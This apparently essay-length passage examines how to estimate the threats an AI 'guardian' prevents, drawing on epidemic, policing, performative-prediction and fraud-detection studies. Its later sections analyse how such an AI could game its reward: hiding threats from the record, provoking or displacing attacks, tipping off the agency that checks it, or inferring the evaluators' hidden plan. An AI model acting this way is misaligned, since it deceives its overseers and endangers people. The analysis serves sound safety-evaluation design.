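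This agreement supports the chemistry but not the assumptions about emissions. Garcia and colleagues assumed growth of 3.5% a year from 1985, which leads to about the same amount of ozone-destroying gas in the middle and later decades of this century as the other team's scenario. The two teams would still have agreed if both were wrong about what industry would have done.

### Deaths without COVID-19 restrictions

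Human behaviour is a single input to the ozone simulations, and CFCs react the same way in the atmosphere whether or not there is a treaty. In an epidemic, human behaviour also changes in response to the outcome, because people stay at home when they see others dying.

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect. This reproduction number averaged about 3.8 before any restrictions. To estimate how many people would have died without restrictions, the researchers held each country's reproduction number at its starting level until 4 May 2020. They calculated that restrictions had averted 3.1 million deaths by that date, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

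Small changes in behaviour greatly affect such a calculation. If each person infects 3.8 others, one case leads to about 3,000 new infections in the sixth round of transmission. If frightened people halve their contacts without a government order, so that each infects 1.9 others, the sixth round has about 47.

Flaxman and colleagues call their no-restrictions world "illustrative only". Their estimate of deaths in that world would be too high if the reproduction number fell even without government action, as they expected. They also left out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which would bias the estimate downward. The range of 2.8 to 3.5 million deaths accounts for neither error. *The lockdown effect*, a study of Sweden, criticizes several analyses for ignoring voluntary caution and crediting the policy with any slowdown in infections.

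The number was cited more widely than its caveats. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state reportedly used the paper in a legal case to justify its policy, arguing that the policy had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium.

Researchers also disagreed about which restrictions had worked. Flaxman and colleagues concluded that lockdowns had cut transmission by 81%, and that they could not use the data to separate the effects of the other measures. Critics reran the original code and looked closely at Sweden, the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. In the model, a ban on public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in each of the other ten countries. The critics suspected that the model was attributing almost the whole fall to whichever measure came last. They did not doubt that the restrictions together had reduced the spread.

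Flaxman and colleagues responded in *Reply to: The effect of interventions on COVID-19* (*Nature*, 2020). Their original paper already contained a partial defence, since lockdowns still had large effects when the model allowed a separate effect in every country. But that check doesn't explain Sweden. Governments introduced their measures within days of one another, and deaths follow infections by weeks, so the timing of deaths is weak evidence of each measure's effect.

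Statisticians call this a problem of practical identifiability. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* defines the term as the ability to tell different parameter values apart using noisy observations. Better data might have made the effects of the separate measures clear, but not the common effect in the ten-region world.

Other models fitted to deaths gave different answers. *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* uses the same estimates of how long fatal illness lasts, but its results appear to contradict the finding that fatal infections in Britain kept rising until the eve of lockdown. Another group built a model in which people differ in how easily they catch the disease or how many contacts they have. The most exposed people then tend to fall ill first, and the epidemic slows sooner. This model fitted the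 deaths in the 11 countries better and gave a lower estimate of deaths without restrictions.

### Defenders who step in and attackers who adapt

The baseline for a guardian is more like the one for the epidemic than the one for the ozone layer, because people would adapt. Removing the guardian from a simulation while leaving everyone else's behaviour unchanged repeats the mistake of holding the reproduction number at 3.8. Governments that suffered a few serious attacks would hire more defenders, share intelligence and restrict dangerous materials, and attackers would look for ways around those defences.

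A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten new threats arise each month for reasons unconnected with earlier attacks, and every successful attack inspires *k* imitators the following month. If a share *s* of all attacks succeeds, the number of threats a month settles at

10 / (1 − k·s),

provided that k·s is below 1. With k at 1.5 and half of all attacks succeeding, the baseline is 40 threats a month. If defenders respond by cutting the success rate to 30%, it is 18. If attackers then find new methods and raise the success rate to 60%, it is 100. The ten original threats are the same in every case.

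The booter operators give some idea of how quickly attackers can adapt. The median time between registering a new domain and having a working site on it was 8 hours after the first seizures and 2 hours after the second. Vu and colleagues suggest that the operators were better prepared the second time, but the samples are too small to rule out chance.

### Simulated attackers and defenders

In an agent-based model, a researcher writes rules for many individual actors, lets them interact and counts what happens. A model of the booter market might contain operators who decide whether to reopen after a seizure and customers who look for another site. The researcher could base the rules on real behaviour. For example, about a quarter of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites visited more than one, so at least some customers already knew of alternatives.

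Unlike a trend, a simulation lets the researcher change the world and see how the actors respond, but many sets of rules can reproduce the same history. For example, 23 of 48 booters never returned after the first wave of seizures, so a researcher might write a rule that each operator quits with a probability of 48%. Under that rule, the chance that all 11 booters would return after the second wave is about 1 in 1,300. All 11 did return, so the rule is almost certainly wrong.

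At least two other rules would fit both waves. Perhaps some operators were always more committed, and the first wave removed the rest. Nine of the 11 had already survived one seizure, and Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only weakly committed operators. Or perhaps operators learned how to recover. These rules lead to different predictions about newcomers who have never lost a domain but have watched others recover. Many will quit after their first seizure if the commitment rule is right, but most will return if operators learn by watching others. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024, and researchers could use those seizures as a test if they recorded their predictions before looking at the results.

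Researchers can also replace the written rules with a language model. They give it a description of a person and a situation, ask what that person would do, and repeat this for thousands of simulated people. The answers may include adaptations that researchers would not have thought to write down. But a baseline depends on how often people do something extremely rare, and realistic individual answers are poor evidence of that frequency.

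Suppose one person in ten million attempts a catastrophic attack each year. With eight billion people, that is 800 threats a year. A simulation in which one person in a million does so would produce 8,000. At either rate, a survey of 10,000 real people would almost certainly include no attackers, so the simulation could match the survey on every question and still give a baseline ten times too high.

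Testing a language model on past events can be misleading because its training data may describe them. If a model trained in 2025 correctly predicts what booter operators did after December 2022, it might be repeating accounts from its training data. A fair test would use events from after that data ends. Developers also train language models not to help with crimes, which may make the simulated attackers more timid than real ones. Neither kind of simulation can have passed the most relevant test, which is predicting how many threats would follow the removal of a worldwide guardian, because nobody has removed one.

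### Testing a simulated baseline

The usual test of a simulation is whether it reproduces past events. When a guardian has run for years, most of the available history comes from the period when it was running, so a simulation can fit that history well and still be almost useless for estimating how many threats would arise without the guardian.

The toy model shows why. Suppose only 5% of attacks succeed with the guardian running, and half would succeed against ordinary defenders without it. The table gives threats per month for three values of *k*, the number of imitators each successful attack inspires.

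| Imitators per successful attack, *k* | Guardian working (5% succeed) | Partial outage (20% succeed) | No guardian (50% succeed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| 1.5 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 40 |
| 1.9 | 11.0 | 16.1 | 200 |

All three versions fit the guarded world about equally well, yet the first has a baseline of 13 and the third has a baseline of 200. Telling those two apart would take more than five years of monthly counts, even for an analyst who somehow knew that exactly ten threats a month have nothing to do with imitation. The baseline depends mostly on imitation, and the record contains little evidence about it because the guardian stops nearly all the attacks that would otherwise succeed and inspire imitators.

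A simulation should therefore have to predict conditions other than those its builders used to tune it. The easiest way to test this is to fit the simulation to part of the record from before deployment, predict the rest, and publish the prediction before anyone compares it with the data. The withheld period should be long, because a baseline for the guardian's tenth year requires predicting ten years ahead. Flaxman and colleagues claim only that their predictions hold over short periods. A two-week forecast made while restrictions are in force mainly tests how well a simulation predicts the world with restrictions.

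Partial outages are more informative, because they bring the world closer to what it would be without the guardian. In the table, an outage that lets 20% of attacks succeed separates the first version, with 11 threats a month, from the third, with 16. Distinguishing the second version, with 14.3, from the third, with 16.1, would take at least three years of such outages, even though their baselines are 40 and 200. An outage closer to complete absence is a better test, but it lets more attacks succeed. Accidental outages would provide some evidence, and operators could also arrange deliberate ones.

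Changes in coverage provide a similar test. Before the guardian enters a new region, the simulation's builders would predict how many threats will arise there and in neighboring regions. A simulation in which attackers never move might correctly predict the drop in threats in the covered region but miss the rise in neighboring ones. The builders should also have to predict what happens when coverage shrinks. Attackers who gave up when the guardian arrived may not return as soon as it leaves, so a simulation that predicts the first change correctly may still get the second wrong.

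Separate teams should also build simulations without seeing one another's work. If their baselines differ widely, at least some are wrong, but agreement may only reflect a shared assumption, as when the ozone teams all assumed steady growth in emissions. Teams that use the same language model to simulate attackers would share that model's errors about them, and a guardian that supplied the simulator or its data could introduce the same error into every team's results. Each team should therefore report how its baseline changes when defenders respond sooner or later, or when attackers adapt faster. If two teams agree only when both assume that defenders do nothing, their agreement is about a scenario that would probably never occur.

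## When the guardian shapes the data

Forecasts, donor regions and simulations all rely on counts of threats. Once a guardian is running, it influences those counts in three ways. It changes which threats occur, which of them anyone detects, and how the detected ones enter the record:

recorded threats = threats that arise × share detected × share recorded.

Suppose 100 threats arise in the year before launch. Human agencies detect and record half of them, so the record contains 50 cases. After launch, deterrence cuts the number of threats to 80. Better sensors detect 80% of those, which is 64, but a new rule that counts linked plots as one case reduces the record to 48. Threats have fallen by 20%, but recorded cases have fallen by only 4%. The record would also contain 48 cases if threats had risen to 120, the sensors had still detected 80% of them, and the new rule had halved the count.

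### More detections from the same number of threats

Better sensors alone can make the world look more dangerous. If the number of threats stays at 100 while the share detected rises from 50% to 80%, recorded threats rise from 50 to 80, an increase of 60%.

This also distorts comparisons between regions. Suppose the new sensors work only in the covered regions, and the uncovered regions stay at 50 detections a year. Difference-in-differences would estimate that the guardian adds 30 threats. Even if the guardian had cut threats from 100 to 70, recorded threats would have risen from 50 to 56.

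A second, independent list of detections can correct the count. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose the guardian detects 80 threats, a separate agency detects 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The guardian found 40 of the agency's 50, or 80%. If the agency's list is a fair sample of all threats, the guardian also found 80% of the total, which must therefore be 100:

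estimated threats = 80 × 50 / 40 = 100.

This works only if being on one list doesn't change a threat's chance of being on the other. The table shows what happens when that condition fails. The true number of threats is 100 in every row.

| Situation | Guardian's list | Agency's list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 80 | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| The guardian tips off the agency | 80 | 50 | 48 | 83 |
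| Some threats are easier for both to detect | 80 | 50 | 46 | 87 |
| The guardian stops 40 threats before the agency can see them | 80 | 30 | 20 | 120 |

A tip-off makes the guardian's coverage look more complete than it is, because the agency spends its time confirming threats the guardian already knew about. The error in the third row arises without any contact between the two. That row assumes that half the threats are careless and half are careful. The guardian detects all of the careless threats and 60% of the careful ones, while the agency detects 80% and 20%. In the last row, the estimate is too high because the guardian works so fast that it removes evidence the agency would have found.

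Chance also affects the estimate, because two independent lists of 80 and 50 threats will usually overlap by between 36 and 44, which gives estimates from 111 down to 91. If another 20 threats use a method that neither observer can detect, the estimate stays at 100 although the true number is 120.

Even a perfect correction gives only the threat rate with the guardian running. To get the baseline rate without it, an analyst still has to estimate how many threats the guardian deterred and how many it provoked.

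### Searching where threats turned up before

A guardian would probably place its sensors where it had found threats before. Police forces have tried something similar with software that predicts where crime will occur, and *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how this can go wrong.

The model has one police officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the system's current estimate of A's share of the crime.

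Even if the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the system may not converge on equal estimates. The long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every long-run share between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The problem is worse when the rates differ. If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, the system eventually sends the officer to B almost every day. Almost all the crimes the officer records are then in B, which makes the decision seem correct.

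Reports from residents reduce the problem because they arrive whether or not an officer is present, but Ensign and colleagues show that they don't remove it. Suppose B has three times as much crime as A, so A has 25% of the total. Their formula gives A about 18% of visits in the long run if reported and discovered crimes count equally, and about 5% if discovered crimes get nine-tenths of the weight.

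They propose changing the data that goes into the prediction software, but not the software itself, so that it can learn the true crime rates. Suppose the officer visits A on 100 days and finds 10 crimes, then visits B on 900 days and finds 99. B appears from the raw counts to have about ten times as much crime, but dividing by the number of visits gives the true rates of 10% and 11%. This correction requires a record of where the officer went, including the days when nothing happened. No correction of this kind can help with a neighbourhood the officer never visits.

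In a guardian's case, regions with few sensors would look safe. If those regions serve as donors, the baseline will be too low and the guardian will seem to prevent fewer threats than it does. If the guardian adds sensors in the donor regions after launch and finds threats that nobody would have noticed before, the baseline can be too high and the guardian can seem to prevent more threats than it does.

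### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performativity is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change people's behavior and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true, as long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

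An accurate forecast of this kind is not a baseline, though. Suppose 120 threats would arise in a year if nobody published a forecast, and that each threat in a published forecast leads defenders to take precautions that deter half a threat. The outcome is then

threats = 120 − 0.5 × forecast.

Without a published forecast, there would have been 120 threats. Publishing a forecast of 120 leads to only 60 threats, so the forecast seems far too high, while publishing a forecast of 80 leads to 80. A guardian that used the accurate forecast of 80 as its baseline would therefore understate the danger by a third.

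Predictions about individual cases have a similar problem when somebody acts on them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction may lead to extra care, which may keep the patient at home and make the prediction look wrong.

Suppose a guardian flags and investigates 100 suspicious DNA orders, 20 of which would have led to attacks, and it stops 19 of the attacks. A new model trained on the results would estimate that 1% of such orders lead to an attack. If the operators believed that estimate and ended the investigations, 20 of the next 100 such orders would lead to attacks, and the next model would estimate the risk at 20%.

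Repeated retraining settles on one model if the data change little enough when the model changes. That model is called performatively stable: it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data give no reason to doubt the model even if a different one would do better. A guardian's baseline model could be stable in this way and agree with each year's records while being wrong about the world without the guardian.

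### Why a fixed rule hides its own effect

To recover the baseline from the guardian's records, an analyst has to separate the effect of dangerous circumstances from the effect of the guardian's response to them. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when this is possible. In their model, X stands for the circumstances, Ŷ for the prediction made from them, and Y for the outcome, which depends on both. They want to know

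E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome in circumstances x if someone set the prediction to ŷ. For a guardian, the interesting case is a prediction of no danger, which would lead it to do nothing.

They prove that this can't in general be answered from the data if a fixed rule determines the prediction from the circumstances. Each set of circumstances then appears with only one prediction, so nobody sees what would have followed a different prediction.

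For example, suppose the guardian sets its alert level in each region at twice the number of hostile groups there. Each group causes five threats a month, and each point of alert removes two:

threats = 5 × groups − 2 × alert level.

A region with 10 groups has an alert level of 20 and therefore 50 − 40 = 10 threats. In every region, the number of threats equals the number of groups, so an analyst could conclude that each group causes one threat and that alerts do nothing. That explanation fits the data perfectly, but it puts the 10-group region's baseline at 10 threats a month when the true baseline is 50.

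Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also bound the error that results from ignoring the effect of predictions. Suppose an analyst learns to predict outcomes from circumstances while one prediction rule is in use, and then applies the results under another rule. If predictions have a straight-line effect of strength α on outcomes, the extra error satisfies

(μ/2) α² d² ≤ extra error ≤ (γ/2) α² d².

Here d² is the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions, and μ and γ depend on how the analyst measures error. With squared error, μ and γ both equal 2, so the extra error is exactly α²d². In the region with 10 groups, α² is 4 and switching off the alerts changes the alert level by 20, so the extra squared error is 4 × 400 = 1,600. This corresponds to a prediction that is off by 40 threats, the difference between 10 and 50.

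Because the difference is squared, doubling the change in the rule quadruples the error. Old data would be a fairly safe basis for predicting the effects of a small adjustment to the guardian's alert levels. But a baseline requires predicting what happens with no alerts, and the more active the guardian has been, the less its records resemble that situation.

### Three ways to recover the effect

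Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which can make it possible to recover the effect of predictions. One is randomness in the predictions, so that similar cases receive different ones. This allows conclusions only about predictions that the old rule sometimes made. If a guardian's alert level varies at random between 18 and 22, the records contain no direct evidence about what would happen at an alert level of zero.

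Another condition is that the prediction rule is more complicated than the direct effect of the circumstances. Suppose the guardian's alert level rises a little faster than in a straight line as the number of groups grows, so that a region with 10 groups has a level of 21 and a region with 20 groups has 44. With the same effects as before, the regions have 8 and 12 threats. If the analyst assumes that both groups and alerts have straight-line effects, only the correct effects, five threats per group and minus two per point of alert, fit the data.

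The estimate depends heavily on the assumption, however. The same counts also fit a world where alerts do nothing and the direct effect of the groups is nonlinear, with threats equal to *x* − 0.02*x*² for *x* groups. That formula gives 8 threats for 10 groups and 12 for 20. The baseline in the smaller region would therefore be 50 under the assumption but 8 under this alternative, and a guardian's evaluators would have to defend their choice with knowledge of how hostile groups behave.

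The remaining condition applies when predictions fall into separate categories, such as "intervene" and "leave alone". If a guardian intervenes in cases with a risk score of 70 or more, cases scoring 69 and 71 should be nearly identical except for the intervention. Comparing them shows what the intervention achieves for cases near the threshold. Extending the result to a case scoring 99 requires assuming that the effects of circumstances and intervention add together. Attackers who knew the threshold could spoil the comparison by keeping their scores just below it.

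The researchers tested these ideas on US census data about income and simulated the effects of predictions on outcomes. When none of the conditions held, giving the analyst's model the old predictions as an extra input made its results worse, even with 200,000 training examples. When any one of them held, even if it was just a little randomness, the same input let the model do about as well as one trained on data from the new rule.

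These results require a record of the predictions. Without one, the analyst can't distinguish a dangerous case that the guardian suppressed from a harmless one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that such records are rare in the datasets researchers use, and recommend that organisations keep them. A guardian's log should therefore contain its risk scores and alert levels for every case, including those where it did nothing.

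Even a complete log would miss some effects. The model assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't change anyone else's outcome, and that predictions don't change the circumstances. A guardian would violate the first assumption if attackers everywhere feared it, and the second if hostile groups disbanded because of it. In the alert example, an analyst who counted only the surviving groups would underestimate the baseline, even if they had the correct effect for each group.

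### Learning from data one has changed

More recently, theorists have studied how well a model can learn when its own predictions have altered the training data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the error of a model that learns from a sample, such as the users in one city, and is then applied to a larger population. The limits loosen as a larger share of the sample reacts to the predictions. More data doesn't fully solve this, because the limits shrink to zero only if that share also shrinks to zero.

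They illustrate the result with German job centres, which may use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 (3%) had a change in their records within 14 days. Treating those changes as reactions to predictions, the researchers calculated that the model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3 on a standard scale. Random sampling accounted for 0.01 of that limit, and the changed records for the other 0.29.

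In the worst case they consider, the sample behaves as predicted and the wider population does the opposite. For example, drivers testing a new navigation app in San Francisco might follow its predictions while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area avoid the roads it recommends. Testing a guardian in three cooperative countries could produce similarly misleading results if attackers elsewhere reacted differently to it.

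Rodemann and colleagues find that the model trained before any predictions took effect has the tightest guarantee. Later samples remain useful for estimating how strongly people react. This suggests that a guardian's evaluators should keep the baseline model and use later records to study reactions, instead of replacing the model with a retrained one every year.

That advice has a drawback, because the guarantee covers only changes caused by predictions. Outside changes, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or new wars, can still make an old model useless. A tighter worst-case limit also doesn't mean that the original model will be more accurate in a given year.

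### A guardian rewarded for a high baseline

So far the guardian has distorted the data only as a by-product of its work. If its reward depends on the baseline, it also has a reason to distort the data. A natural way to reward a guardian for preventing threats is

reward = baseline − observed threats.

Suppose we estimate the baseline by difference-in-differences, and each extra threat recorded in the uncovered regions raises it by one. The baseline is 100 threats and the covered regions have 60 observed threats, so the reward is the difference, 40. The table shows five ways the guardian can increase the reward.

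| What the guardian does | Baseline | Observed threats | Reward | Real change in threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deters ten attacks in covered regions | 100 | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| Leaves ten threats there out of the record | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Detects ten more existing threats in uncovered regions | 110 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Provokes ten attacks in uncovered regions | 110 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Drives ten attacks from covered to uncovered regions | 110 | 50 | 60 | 0 |

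Only the first protects anyone overall. The last, displacement, earns the guardian twice as much reward, because each displaced attack lowers the observed count and raises the baseline. Displacement already biases comparisons between regions, and this reward would encourage the guardian to displace more attacks.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show in *Agent Incentives* how to find such problems before building a system. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and special symbols mark the agent's decision and its reward. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can increase its reward by influencing that variable. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward.

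One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict.

For the guardian, the chains are

guardian's decision → data from uncovered regions → baseline → reward

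and

guardian's decision → record in covered regions → observed threats → reward.

By the theorem, the guardian could therefore have an incentive to influence the data in both places. The theorem doesn't measure how strong either incentive is. It also applies to agents that choose the best available action for their reward, and a real guardian might never discover how to influence the data or might have other goals that prevent it from doing so. But a designer who sees these chains in the diagram has a good reason to remove them before testing whether the guardian would exploit them.

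### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommendation system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. The system then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. The equivalent for a guardian would be a baseline fixed before launch, which it could not raise by provoking attacks. But a fixed baseline of 100 would soon be out of date. If the world became more dangerous for reasons unrelated to the guardian, the guardian would lose reward.

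*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general method. It calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state that part should be in and deliberate action could easily do harm there. The agent receives credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. To calculate the reward, the designers replace the delicate part's actual state with an estimate of what it would have been if the agent had taken some default action.

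Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

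For the guardian, the delicate part would be the data used to estimate the baseline. If provoking ten attacks raised the measured baseline from 100 to 110, the reward calculation would still use the 100 expected under the default action. Provoking or displacing attacks would no longer increase the guardian's reward through the baseline.

The designers have to choose the default action and estimate its results. Farquhar and colleagues describe three options:

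- simulate what would happen if the agent followed a trusted default policy
- use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes
- hold it at its current state

If the default policy is to do nothing, the first option requires simulating the world without the guardian, which is the very baseline we are trying to estimate. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive if the guardian can't influence it, so this circularity matters less than it seems. But the public needs an accurate estimate, so it may be better to use one baseline for the guardian's reward and another for judging its performance.

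Separating the two works only if the judgement doesn't affect the guardian's reward. If reviewers use the second baseline to decide how much authority the guardian keeps, and more authority helps it earn reward, then its decisions again affect its reward, by changing the data, then the baseline, then its authority. Designers would have to exclude this effect from the reward as well, which means predicting years in advance how reviewers will respond to the guardian.

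The method also leaves the guardian with an incentive to under-record threats in the regions it covers. Designers can't fix this by treating the observed count as delicate and ignoring the guardian's influence on it, because the guardian's job is to reduce threats. They would need someone else to count the threats.

Another limit is that an agent with no incentive to cause harm can still cause it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective in a simulation where users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The objective slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and it didn't meaningfully reduce the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Similarly, a guardian that gained nothing from provoking attacks could still provoke them through ordinary surveillance.

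Finally, when an agent's actions have consequences over more than one step, designers generally can't use experiments to learn the effects this method relies on. They need a simulation or further assumptions. A guardian's designers would normally face this problem, since a grievance may take years to produce an attack.

### Choosing donors, dates and models

People can also distort a baseline without touching the data, by picking the analysis that gives the number they want. Companies that sell the guardian would want a high number, and governments that resent it might want a low one.

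Whoever sets the baseline can change it considerably by choosing which years to include. Suppose a region had 90, 100, 110, 100 and 140 threats in the five years before the AI's launch. Averaging all five years gives a baseline of 108, while using only the last year gives 140. Both choices are defensible, because a longer period reduces the effect of chance and a recent year better reflects current conditions.

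The choice of donors can inflate the baseline estimate just as much. Suppose an analyst tries 20 reasonable sets of donors, the true baseline is 100, and each estimate is right on average with a typical random error of 15. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 128 on average. Estimates that share data have related errors, so the real exaggeration would be smaller, but a reader who sees only the highest estimate can't tell how many sets the analyst tried.

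Simulations offer even more freedom. Economists often tune a model by choosing a few "moments", such as averages or variances, and adjusting the model until it reproduces them. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) shows that, in the settings it studies, a suitable choice of moments can make a model produce any parameter value as its unique answer. In many cases the reported uncertainty hardly increases, so the result doesn't look suspicious. The paper discusses restricting the choice of moments, asking researchers to justify it, and having them commit to it in advance.

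In *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, Spiess (2025) studies how to design rules for analyzing experiments when researchers have their own preferences. Adjusting for differences between participants can make an estimate more precise, but it also lets researchers search for an adjustment that gives the answer they want. Spiess shows that requiring an unbiased procedure, one that is right on average, can align the researcher's interests with the public's.

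Suppose, for example, that the true value is 100 and an analyst wants an estimate as close as possible to 150. Every unbiased procedure gives 100 on average, which is 50 too low for the analyst, so the analyst can get closer only by reducing random error, which the public also wants. The requirement to be unbiased has to cover the whole procedure, including any choices the analyst makes after seeing the data.

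Spiess considers an experiment, where unbiased procedures exist. There may be no unbiased procedure when a guardian acts worldwide, because the data can't separate the effect it has everywhere from a trend with outside causes. In that case, rules for analysts can prevent selective reporting but can't guarantee that the agreed method is right on average.

### Safeguards for the data and the analysis

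To measure detection, evaluators need sensors that the guardian neither runs nor supplies with information. Some should be old sensors that keep working as they did before the guardian's launch. Suppose an old network detects half of all threats both before and after launch. If threats fall from 100 to 80, its count falls from 50 to 40, so evaluators can measure the 20% drop without knowing the network's detection rate. This method fails if attackers learn to avoid the old sensors.

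To study how the guardian changes the threats, evaluators need data from before its deployment and the original baseline model. They should store copies where the guardian can't alter them and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits it. They also need a log of the guardian's predictions and actions, including which version made each decision. If operators randomise any of its actions, the log should include the probabilities they used.

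The main safeguard for reporting is an analysis plan that people outside the guardian's organisation write before they see the results and then carry out themselves. The plan should specify the donor regions, dates, model and definition of a threat, and what to do if a donor region becomes unusable. Outside reviewers could also classify a sample of raw cases under the old definition to check whether a change in the record comes from a change in the definition.

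However, the guardian can learn from a published plan which data will matter. If it knows that three countries will serve as donors, it knows where extra detections or provoked attacks would raise the baseline. Evaluators could publish only a cryptographic hash of the plan and reveal the text later, but a guardian with worldwide surveillance might still discover its contents.

The word "independent" has the same problem. An agency can have its own staff and budget and still rely on the guardian's software, threat warnings or protection. For the two-list estimate, the agency is independent if the guardian's detections don't change the agency's chance of detecting the same threats. For the incentive problem, it is independent if the guardian's decisions can't affect the guardian's reward through the agency's reports, even indirectly.

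Evaluators could test for tip-offs by planting harmless imitation threats. Suppose they plant 20 equally conspicuous ones, and the guardian finds 16 and the agency finds 10. If the two work independently, about eight should appear on both lists, and there is only about a 4% chance that the guardian's list will include all ten of the agency's finds. If it does, the evaluators should look for a leak.

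A guardian that recognised the imitations could pass this test by sharing information only about real threats. It could also influence the agency without tipping it off, for instance by persuading its managers that some kinds of threat aren't worth looking for. The pre-deployment archive is safer from such influence, provided nobody has altered it, but it contains no information about how the world has changed since launch.

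## Withholding protection at random to create a comparison

A guardian's operators could collect new data on what happens without it by withholding it in a few randomly chosen cases, regions or months. Whether a case was protected would then be unrelated to how dangerous it was, so a difference in outcomes would show the guardian's effect. The drawback is that some people would go without its protection.

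### Payments that a fraud model would block

Stripe, an online payments company, uses a machine-learning model to score each payment for fraud risk and block the riskiest. Cardholders don't dispute blocked payments, so Stripe cannot see whether those payments were fraudulent. Michael Manapat explained in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, that Stripe let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked and waited to see which ones cardholders disputed.

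In Manapat's invented example, the model scores a million payments and gives 100,000 of them more than 50, the threshold for blocking. Stripe releases a random 5% of these, or 5,000, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 must be fraudulent. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through anyway. The model therefore catches about 80,000 frauds out of 90,000, or 89%. (Real fraud is much rarer. Stripe's *How we built it* puts it at about one payment in 1,000.)

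Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If y_i is 1 when released case *i* is a real fraud and 0 when it isn't, and p_i is the chance that Stripe would release it, then

estimated frauds = Σ y_i / p_i,

where the sum covers only the released cases. A fraud with a 5% chance of release appears in the sum one time in 20 and counts as 20 when it does, so on average it counts as one.

The chance of release can vary from case to case. Manapat recommends releasing many of the payments that score 51, which may well be honest, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those that score 100, which are almost certainly fraudulent. He compares this to spending a monthly budget for deliberately allowed fraud where the model's predictions are least certain. But a payment released with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000 payments, so Stripe's estimates, which covered a moving 90-day window,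 jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Some researchers guess what would have happened to blocked payments so that they don't have to release any. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses proxy labels in place of the missing outcomes. In a replay of past data, a system tuned with the proxies caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a standard model did. With the true outcomes, it caught 15.0 points more. The proxy result is close enough to be useful to a payment company but, according to the paper, the proxies don't establish whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

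### Fifty flagged cases out of a thousand

Suppose a guardian flags 1,000 suspected threats a month. Its operators pick 50 at random and leave them to human defenders, who keep the suspects under watch. Ten of the 50 prove to be real. Each case had a 5% chance of selection, so the estimate is 10 × 20 = 200 real threats among the 1,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 90 to 310. After a year with the same results each month, the operators would have left 600 cases to human defenders and found 120 real threats, and the interval for the monthly figure would narrow to about 170 to 230.

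Reviewers would learn from this that about four in five of the guardian's interventions affect people who would have done no harm, but not how many threats the guardian deters or provokes. Releasing 50 random cases would reveal about 30 real threats for either of the two invented guardians with identical logs, although one has a baseline of 1,500 and the other 100.

Stripe's estimate has the same limit. It shows what would happen if Stripe stopped blocking payments and the same payments kept arriving. It doesn't account for thieves who already avoid Stripe because of its fraud model, or for how many of them would come back if they heard the model was gone.

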